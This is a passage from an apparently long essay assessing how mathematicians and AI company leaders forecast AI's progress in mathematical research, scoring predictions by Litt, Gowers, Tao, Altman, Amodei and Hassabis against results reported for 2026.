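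Traders on Besiroglu's market were more optimistic than Litt, putting the chance at 63% when there were 190 of them and again when there were 293. One sceptic gave a probability in the single digits, arguing that models made serious mistakes on any non-standard question and would need "a completely different approach", perhaps full integration with Lean, to write 25 pages without an error. Many of the 2026 results did rely on Lean. Another trader thought AI might qualify by finding a construction that people had considered impossible and writing about its consequences. The 2026 disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures both depended on such constructions.

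A third trader argued that winning the bet would mean AI progress was already running away. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, a company could match its yearly output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce 100 times as much, which the trader thought would be worth more than a year of all human research in mathematics. The trader assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write thousands of others on whatever subjects mattered. Litt had made a similar assumption, which turned out to be one of his main mistakes.

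### How Litt changed his mind

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Litt called this "immensely impressive" but pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed several obstacles to autonomous research, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, though he acknowledged that some might already have been solved.

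In an interview that Epoch AI published on 29 January 2026, Litt still put the chance at around 25%, or a little higher. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, and expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in that time, and none by an AI working autonomously. By late November, people and AI had settled two, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. His forecast about autonomous solutions holds only if "autonomously" is read strictly, because mathematicians at OpenAI worked with the models on Navier–Stokes.

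Litt reversed his position on the bet in February, in the essay "Mathematics in the Library of Babel" (title as given in Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026, *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*). "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*). AI had not yet solved a famous problem, and that month Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, credited it only with helping on "minor longstanding problems". Litt changed his forecast because he had decided that he was misjudging the existing models, let alone the next ones. He did so three months before the unit distance result, when most of the evidence that would convince other people had yet to appear.

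Litt conceded the bet to Besiroglu in early August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results. His concession was a forecast, since the *Annals* had not yet accepted any AI-written paper. He told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon".

Cost was no longer an obstacle. Willison (2026) takes OpenAI's estimate of $2,000 to apply to each of the ten results, but even then each cost no more than a fiftieth of the $100,000 limit. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, but if those cost the same, AI could fail 49 times for each success and stay within the limit. Epoch AI's tests of Astra on Erdős problems included failures, and the cost ranged from about $10,000 to $44,000 per problem solved. However, solutions to those problems would be easier to publish in a good journal than in the *Annals*.

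None of Astra's ten results was mainly about number theory, the subject named in the bet. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fits the terms much better, especially if it was one of the results in that release that came from a single prompt. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis fits less well, because Levent Alpöge supplied some of the ideas. AI had arguably met the terms by December 2026, although a strict judge could ask for more papers of the same quality. If the terms were met, a 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56 and the market's 63% gets 0.14.

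### Why research was supposed to resist AI

Other mathematicians shared Litt's doubts. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer discussed the limits of AI in proving original results. EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research* (2026) summarises the interview. Litt's interview with Epoch AI sets out the arguments for such doubts most fully, and some of those arguments have held up better than others.

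One of Litt's arguments was that research takes too long. Models in January couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and he saw no reason why mathematics would be an exception. A problem he first heard about in 2016 took him until 2024 to solve, partly because the solution relied on a result that other mathematicians didn't prove until 2023. He expected AI to start doing good mathematical research at about the same time as it could do software projects of similar length.

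AI got around this obstacle partly by working in parallel. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. The argument was right that major problems need a lot of work, but that work didn't have to take a long time. The argument applies better to the Riemann proof, where an expert worked with Claude for months and chose the direction.

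Planning and unclear rewards are related difficulties. A model learns from feedback on whether it succeeded, but in research nobody may know for years whether a half-finished idea is any good. Lean solves part of this problem by checking each step of a proof, and the results of 2026 suggest that this is enough for proving many hard theorems. It doesn't help with deciding which theorems are worth proving, because there is no comparable check for that.

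The argument that models would be weak in subjects with little training data failed fastest. Litt thought models were better than he was at proving inequalities, a subject with plenty of examples to learn from, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added one or two steps of reasoning. Six months later Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry, and proofs of the quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses followed in number theory.

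Litt also worried that there were only three or four good models and that they solved much the same problems, whereas mathematicians think in many different ways. Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath runs had shown the same overlap. But Fable solved five of the problems that Astra had solved and used basically the same argument on only one, so the models are less alike than their benchmark scores suggested.

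Litt's argument about new concepts has not been refuted. When a mathematician meets a new object, he said, "you try to make friends with it", by playing with examples and special cases until it becomes familiar. His example was Peter Scholze's recent theory of "Gestalten", a new kind of space. A model can read Scholze's paper, but Litt thought it couldn't become properly familiar with the theory unless a company trained a new model, which costs far more than asking a person to learn it. The big results of 2026 are a poor test of this claim because they drew heavily on mathematics that was already in the literature.

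The other argument that mostly still holds is about theory building. Litt said he would be impressed by an interesting new definition, a good new question, a new theory or a new technique. The Riemann proof may contain a new technique, though Alpöge had some of the starting ideas. The best-known results still include none of the other three, and all of them answer questions that people asked. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly told Johnson in June that "these models don't have broader agendas".

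The weakest part of Litt's forecast was the assumption that solving a major problem requires building a theory first. He expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to resemble André Weil's proof for curves, and Alpöge and Claude did start from a later proof of Weil's theorem. But Litt also presumed that mathematicians would have to develop objects and theories that didn't yet exist. The actual proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so AI's weakness at inventing theories mattered less than he had expected.

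### Breadth in place of human skills

Explaining his mistake to Be Giant, Litt said he had been puzzled in 2025 that the models weren't doing excellent mathematics, because a person who knew as much almost certainly would have been. He concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. They then acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and others turned out not to be necessary. Models still lack many human skills, he said, but they are so superhuman in other areas that "they can substitute for the missing ones".

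The unit distance proof shows how this can work. A point (a, b) on a square grid can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The diagonal steps that make the grid useful correspond to numbers such as (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from 0. OpenAI's model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of larger ones that contain many more such numbers. The construction works only if the root discriminant, a measure of each system's complexity, stays below a fixed limit as the systems grow. A 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides sequences with that property.

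In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues identify the use of ever larger number systems as a new ingredient, but trace the other crucial ideas to earlier work. Researchers had already used similar sequences of number systems to construct codes and pack spheres. A person would have needed to know both this area of number theory and Erdős's problem, and to have a reason to look for a counterexample when most experts probably believed the conjecture. The model could draw on both subjects and spend effort on an unlikely idea.

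The mathematician Will Sawin read the model's proof and saw that it could be simplified by using one well-chosen prime number instead of many. Litt, Timothy Gowers and their coauthors call that part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". This is only weak evidence of a difference between people and AI, since people's first proofs often get simplified too.

Gowers developed a similar explanation in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He noticed that nearly all of AI's most famous results were examples or counterexamples. He doubted that models had a special talent for these, because mathematicians look for examples in almost every proof. He thought it more likely that models do well wherever the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Mathematicians sometimes find counterexamples this way, by going through a stock of familiar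 objects. They may instead start with a guess that fails, work out why and repair it, which depends less on trying many standard ideas and requires a sense of whether the repairs are making progress.

Gowers calls that sense a "nose". Suppose each step of a proof has ten plausible continuations, and a good mathematician can rule out all but two. For a five-step proof, the mathematician has 32 paths to consider and a computer without a nose has 100,000. A computer that tries paths a million times faster will still finish far sooner. For a ten-step proof, the numbers are 1,024 and ten billion, and the same computer takes about ten times as long as the mathematician. For twenty steps, it takes about 100 million times as long. Speed can make up for the lack of a nose on many problems, but not on the deepest ones.

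Gowers drew his evidence partly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. Its replies often described reducing his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times" without progress. He thought training might not fix this, because published proofs leave out failed attempts, a point also raised in the FrontierMath interviews, and because a model that can search very fast gains less from searching carefully. He suggested penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

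Part of this account was soon out of date. In August AI's strongest theorems were less impressive than its counterexamples, but the Riemann proof in November changed that. Gowers thought models would probably develop a nose "quite soon". The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that he was not predicting that they would stall.

Gowers also said that he would be convinced by an AI proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 proof about the cap-set problem. This problem generalises a question about the card game Set, in which players look for certain groups of three cards. One can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without such a group, and the problem asks how this maximum grows if the cards have more features. The 2016 proof gave a far better upper limit than any before it, by a method that Gowers had never thought of trying and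 that other mathematicians quickly began to use.

The quasi-Riemann proof probably falls short, because a mathematician whose techniques it uses described it as a synthesis of well-known ideas. The Riemann proof is a better candidate, but too few mathematicians understand it to say whether the method is natural in hindsight.

### Gowers's long-range forecast

Long before language models existed, Gowers expected computers to transform mathematics. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really* dates his vision of mathematics without mathematicians to 1999, and says that he considers it very likely, though it doesn't make him "feel particularly happy". In G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* he said that automatic theorem proving might in the extreme end up "putting us out of business". His 1999 conference essay *Rough structure and classification* has a section called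 "Will mathematics exist in 2099?", which argues that computers will transform pure mathematical research during the next century. By 2026 that transformation was already happening.

Gowers predicted the outcome more accurately than the method. The abstract of his older lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?* (Gowers), contrasts programs that imitate how people find proofs with programs that exploit a computer's speed and memory. He argued that returning to the first kind would be "essential" for further progress. Language models do learn from human writing, but by his own account in August they succeed largely through wide knowledge and fast search. Christian Szegedy was also less accurate about the method than the outcome, as he expected progress to come from translating papers into formal language.

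The speed surprised even Gowers. One of Astra's August results was on a Ramsey number problem that he had worked on and hadn't necessarily expected anyone to solve in his lifetime. In May he had tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which did PhD-level research in under two hours without human help, according to The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*. He then predicted that students starting a PhD in 2026 would see research "changed out of all recognition" by the time they finished, in 2029 at the earliest.

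Others went further. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University predicted in June, in *Opinion 196* (Zeilberger, 2026), that people would "very soon" do mathematics only for fun, apart from about fifty professionals who would compete in tournaments like chess grandmasters. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, worries that the field is in jeopardy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Neither remark has a deadline, but Zeilberger's describes a recognisable outcome, and it is still far from true.

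Kevin Buzzard was more cautious in the abstract of a ChatGPT-era talk, *Will computers prove theorems?* (Buzzard). He guessed that within ten years nobody would be able to type in the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get a correct proof. He thought machines might give people mathematical ideas by then, and they already have. The guess about the button has held so far because Claude needed Alpöge's guidance, but it nearly failed with years still to run.

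### Tao's trustworthy co-author

In June 2023, Terence Tao predicted in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023) that the AI of 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author" for research mathematicians if it was used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. GPT-4, the best model at the time, could suggest promising leads, but its mathematics was often nonsense. Because the text looked expert, Tao couldn't rely on the usual signs of a bad argument and had to read it line by line.

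Tao's later assessments grew steadily more favorable. In September 2024 he compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and that November he expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to resist AI for several years. He later told Quanta Magazine that 2025 was when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". In March 2026 he said AI "saves more time than it wastes", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). He was using it to search the literature, write code and test ideas he would once have considered too unlikely to be worth hours of work. But he still considered models assistants rather than peers, and found them less useful as a source of deep original ideas.

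In March, then, the prediction was only partly true. By the end of the year AI had contributed to results far beyond what most human co-authors could offer, so Tao's timing was roughly right and, if anything, he underestimated how much AI would contribute. Whether AI was "trustworthy" depends on his condition about tools. In June's First Proof test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that wasn't in the paper it cited. Three of OpenAI's October papers that came without Lean code were retracted within about a month. Such mistakes would make a co-author seem untrustworthy, but a proof checker can catch them.

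Epoch AI's count of preprints gives some idea of how widely mathematicians use AI in this way. The share that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August 2026, but only 6% in August credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The 6% is the better test of Tao's prediction, since people don't usually become co-authors for looking up references. Even that figure measures how many people use AI, whereas Tao was predicting what it could do for those who use it properly, so the low share in April is not evidence that he was wrong.

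Part of the rise may also reflect a greater willingness to mention AI, and the mathematics in a paper that acknowledges AI may still be wrong. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new algebraic geometry preprints that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, in the title or abstract. He told Epoch AI that all but one were nonsense, apparently written by language models.

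By August 2026, Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, was using language models "fairly frequently" (Pixton, *Large Language Models in Math*, 2026), but he expected their usefulness to differ greatly from one mathematician to another. An average across all preprints can also hide the difference between a subject where AI is already a valued collaborator and one where it mostly helps with searches.

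## AI company leaders' predictions of new discoveries

The heads of AI companies also predicted discoveries by specific dates, and at least one prediction was too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. By September 2026, its models had disproved a famous Erdős conjecture and settled a Millennium Prize problem.

### Novel insights and small discoveries

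In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Mowshowitz called this "a bold prediction" in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but noted that a lot depended on what the words meant. "Likely" could mean anything from 55% to 90%, and Altman gave no test for a novel insight.

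If any new and correct piece of mathematics counts, Altman's prediction came true within about four months, when Ernest Ryu produced a proof with ChatGPT's help. But the proof also depended on Ryu's judgment, so it is debatable whether the system figured anything out. A stricter test would require the AI to find an idea that surprises experts. The unit distance disproof of May 2026 passes that test because it used number theory in an unexpected way, so by this standard Altman's forecast was on time.

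In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that leading models "gained the ability to do mathematical research" in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They also think this comes "at a steep price" for their profession, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the AI companies.

OpenAI's next forecast was more specific and less accurate. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), posted on 6 November, the company expected the "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that AI would be able to make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, though it added that it could be wrong.

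The forecast for 2026 was far too low. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes results were much bigger than the very small discoveries it predicted. OpenAI may have been cautious because one of its vice-presidents had deleted the Erdős claim weeks earlier. The company wasn't pessimistic in general. In the same statement, it described current systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher.

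The forecast for 2028 came true more than a year early, but it is harder to fault. Someone who gave significant discoveries a 50% chance of coming by the end of 2026 and a 90% chance by 2028 could honestly say they were pretty confident about 2028. OpenAI evidently didn't hold that view, since it wrote separately about 2026, but its sentence about 2028 is compatible with it.

### OpenAI's research intern

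In October 2025, after a livestream with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Altman posted more exact dates (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). OpenAI's internal goal for September 2026 was an automated "research intern" that would use hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Its goal for March 2028 was a "true automated AI researcher". Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

Pachocki explained that an "AI researcher" here is an AI that does research, "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Decoder reported at the time that the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly, and the researcher to run whole projects independently.

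On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result, and that most of its evidence is about spending.

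By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using over $600 of AI computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using over $7,000. AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had acquired much more computing since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

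None of these figures measures how much faster the research went. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code, and agents make the coding four times as fast. The coding now takes 10 days, but the other 60 days remain, so the project takes 70 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity.

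OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since the definition requires only "human direction", but it suggests that the intern needs frequent supervision on tasks that take days.

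In October's First Proof test, independent referees accepted seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. This result helps make OpenAI's claim to have met its intern forecast believable, though the test covered mathematics rather than AI research. The forecast was on time by a definition that OpenAI chose after setting the goal.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 isn't due yet, and its wording has varied. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions. Elsewhere OpenAI has said more modestly that by then it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI working with its staff. A system that did half of the research on questions chosen by people would meet the more modest goal but not the one Fortune described.

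AI seems to have the furthest to go in choosing research questions. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal share. That measure may understate AI's role, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing its code. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Amodei's Nobel-level AI

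In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what might happen after "powerful AI" arrives. He defined this as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and his first example of what it could do was proving unsolved mathematical theorems. It would also work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

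Amodei and his company have restated the date several times since:

| Date | Source | When powerful AI might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | "as early as 2026", but possibly much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "late 2026 or early 2027" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | perhaps in "1–2 years", but possibly much later |
| 2026 | Amodei | likely if current trends last "a year or two longer" |

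The second row comes from recommendations that Anthropic sent to the White House. The company cited Amodei's essay for its dates, but the essay said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, whereas Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Expecting it then presumably means giving those months at least an even chance, while someone who says it could come as early as 2026 might give that a 10% chance. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the middle of 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have been too early, but Amodei's won't, because he allowed for a much later date.

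In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returned to the more cautious form of the forecast, giving powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. The earliest date was now about a year later than in the first essay, published fifteen months before. In another 2026 essay, Amodei made the forecast conditional on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably as companies train it with more computing power.

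The mathematical example came true in 2026. In January, Amodei said only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems, which was accurate when their successes were a handful of Erdős problems. By August, Astra and Claude Fable had each solved several well-known problems within weeks of each other.

Amodei's forecast about mathematics was on time, but his forecast about powerful AI as a whole is still open. Proving theorems was only one example of the first of six properties he listed for powerful AI. Claude still needed Levent Alpöge's ideas and direction for the Riemann proof, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, a hundredth of the million copies Amodei imagined. Counting the Riemann proof as confirmation of the whole prediction assumes that an AI this good at proofs must be equally good at biology and engineering.

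### Hassabis on a Millennium problem

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that the company would have a solution to a Millennium Prize problem within a year to a year and a half, according to the background text of Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* That meant between January and July 2026.

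Google DeepMind was working on the Navier-Stokes problem with a team that included Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. By November 2025, researchers from the company and several universities had used neural networks to find unstable singularities in fluid equations, according to Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025). An unstable singularity is a blowup that occurs only if the fluid starts in exactly the right way, just as a pencil stays on its tip only if it is perfectly balanced. Gómez-Serrano expected the first success to come for fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. He told Scientific American that "the natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler".

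Traders on Manifold gave this team a 13% chance of publishing a Navier–Stokes solution in time. The first proof came from OpenAI on 8 September, and the second from Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge in November. Hassabis's forecast was wrong about Google DeepMind, but it was only one to two months too early about AI in general, which is very close given that many people expected a solution in the 2030s.

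A strict scoring rule would not reflect how close Hassabis came. Suppose he had given an 80% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of July 2026. No solution came by then, so his Brier score would be 0.64, while a sceptic who gave 5% would get an almost perfect 0.0025. With a deadline at the end of September, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.90. A forecast with a single date should be judged partly by how far off it was, and by that measure Hassabis did far better than the Manifold traders, whose median date in July 2025 was around the end of 2032.

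### Asking a question worth answering

Hassabis was much more cautious about whether AI could pose original questions. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he told his Google colleague James Manyika that AI still lacked "true creativity". He thought coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder than solving a difficult problem. He made the same distinction in an interview with CMSWire, saying that human-level AI would have to invent a "breakthrough conjecture" or a new theory of physics. In June 2026, after the unit distance result, Semafor reported that he still thought AI lacked the creativity to form a genuinely new concept.

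He gave no date for these abilities, so his prediction is only that AI will solve great problems before it poses them. That has held so far. In November AI helped prove the hypothesis he had used as his example, but it hasn't yet posed a comparable one.

Hassabis proposed a test for this kind of creativity. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein arrived at in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. In a mathematical version, developers could stop the training data at 1858 and see whether the model proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann published in 1859.

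Testing a model on past discoveries has a big advantage, because mathematicians already know that Riemann's conjecture is important but may need decades to judge a new one. However, there is far less writing from before 1910 than modern models learn from, so a model might fail for lack of training data even if the same kind of model would be creative with more. Modern knowledge could also leak into the training data through later editions and commentaries, in which case a success would prove little. Even without these problems, Hassabis would want to see several examples of invention, along with broad tests for weaknesses, before he was convinced.

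### Why mathematics came before medicine and physics

Hassabis looks for three features in a scientific problem before giving it to AI: an enormous space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn what that space is like, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn from about 150,000 known structures and aim for the stable shape.

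A proof in Lean fits the same description. A model can combine steps in a vast number of ways, it can learn from Mathlib and from its own failed attempts, and it can use the checker to find out whether a proof is correct. There is no such check for whether a conjecture is good. Medicine often has a clear measure of success, such as whether patients recover, but the results take a long time to arrive.

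Suppose a discovery takes ten rounds of trial and error, each depending on the result of the last. If a model needs an hour to think of a proof step and a minute to check it, ten rounds take about ten hours. If each round is a three-month animal experiment, ten rounds take two and a half years, even if the model thinks instantly. More copies of the model can test other ideas at the same time, but they can't shorten this sequence.

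Amodei made this argument himself in 2024. He wrote that biology depends on experiments that run at the speed of living cells, on data that are often poor, and on systems so complex that it is hard to isolate a cause. He still expected large gains. He estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up the rest of the field, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that this rate could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers.

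His reasoning resembles what happened in mathematics. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Similarly, the theorem behind the unit distance disproof dates from the 1960s, but nobody had connected it to Erdős's problem. If AI is good at finding such connections, it may find them in biology too. Biologists would still have to make the tool work in cells, whereas a computer or a few specialists can confirm a connection in mathematics within days.

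Amodei's essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Even if it arrived in early 2027, his predictions for biology and medicine would be due between 2032 and 2037. Evidence from early 2026 was modest compared with that in mathematics. A report by OpenAI (2026) on scientists' use of its models described help with reading papers, writing code, analysing data and planning experiments, which is useful but doesn't amount to a discovery.

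Company leaders disagree about how much AI could advance physics. Altman wondered in June 2025 whether, by about 2035, people might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to beginning to colonise space the next. Amodei doubted that intelligence alone would help so much, because particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He thought even a superintelligent AI might mainly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

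The Yang–Mills proof of October 2026 fits Amodei's argument, because it concerned a theory that physicists already used and needed no new measurements. A new theory of particles would have to wait for an experiment that could distinguish it from competing theories. Altman's prediction isn't due for years, and "solving" a field of physics is too vague to score anyway.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, gave a much earlier date. When his company launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he expected Grok to discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026, and that it might discover new physics in 2026. The deadline for the technology forecast is 31 December, but "useful new technology" could mean a slightly better algorithm or a new kind of engine. The physics forecast can't be refuted, because he said only that it might happen. The Yang–Mills result doesn't fulfil it, since that result came from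 a different company and concerned a theory from the 1950s.

### Interests, inside knowledge and control

Company leaders have an incentive to make bold forecasts, which can attract investors, customers and staff. According to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), Altman's statements often sound like "hustles" or "pitches", and even the sincere ones read like science fiction. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they describe AI's benefits, and that he tried not to spend too much time "talking your book" (promoting what one stands to profit from).

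But a company's interest in the outcome doesn't always push its forecast upwards. In the same November 2025 statement in which it predicted very small discoveries, OpenAI argued that AI at roughly its current level should face minimal additional regulation. That argument is easier to make if AI will soon do only modest things. But OpenAI also described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, and there is no good evidence that it kept the forecast low on purpose. The forecast turned out to be too low, so a reader who discounted it as hype would have been even further off.

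Leaders can also help make their forecasts come true. OpenAI decided when its AI intern was good enough to meet its forecast, and it could spend millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, which no survey respondent could do. When a company hits its own target, that is evidence of both good planning and good forecasting, and outsiders can rarely tell how much is due to each. These advantages don't guarantee success, since Hassabis had money, models and a team working on Navier–Stokes, and a competitor still got the result first.

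In defence of the leaders, several of their forecasts were closer than those of people with less at stake:

| Subject | Company forecast | Independent forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem | Hassabis, January 2025: by about July 2026 | LEAP's median expert, autumn 2025: 10% by the end of 2027 | Navier–Stokes in September |
| AI produces important mathematics | OpenAI, November 2025: 2028 or later | Daniel Litt, January 2026: about 25% for *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | Unit distance in May; Litt conceded in August |
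| AI matches top researchers | Amodei, October 2024: possibly 2026 | Richard Borcherds, November 2024: about 2034 for automating most mathematical research | Not clearly reached |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the independent experts. LEAP's question and Litt's bet both required more than a correct proof. Borcherds was talking about automating a whole profession, while Amodei gave only an earliest date. The gap would probably be smaller if they had all answered the same question under the same rules.

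The table also leaves out leaders' many forecasts on other subjects. In March 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months, a timeline that proved too short. A leader who makes twenty bold predictions and is remembered for the three that came true will look like a much better forecaster than a mathematician who made one careful bet and lost.

Terence Tao, who was outside the AI companies, predicted in 2023 that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by 2026. His prediction was about as accurate as any from the companies, and he made it before any of the statements in the table. Christian Szegedy also named 2026; he worked in industry but based his forecast on an argument he had published.

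One possible reason the leaders predicted dates more accurately is that they see models months before the public does. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew in August 2026 that Astra could solve famous problems, but the public couldn't use it until September. Early access can't explain much of the accuracy of forecasts made in 2024 or early 2025, though, because the models behind the 2026 results didn't exist yet.

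A simpler explanation is that the leaders expected the existing trend to continue, while many experts expected an obstacle to stop it. Amodei openly bases his dates on scaling laws. Anyone could have made the same assumption from public data, and Ajeya Cotra did in her fairly accurate January 2026 forecast of Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI knew more about its own models than Cotra did, and two months earlier it had still expected very small discoveries.
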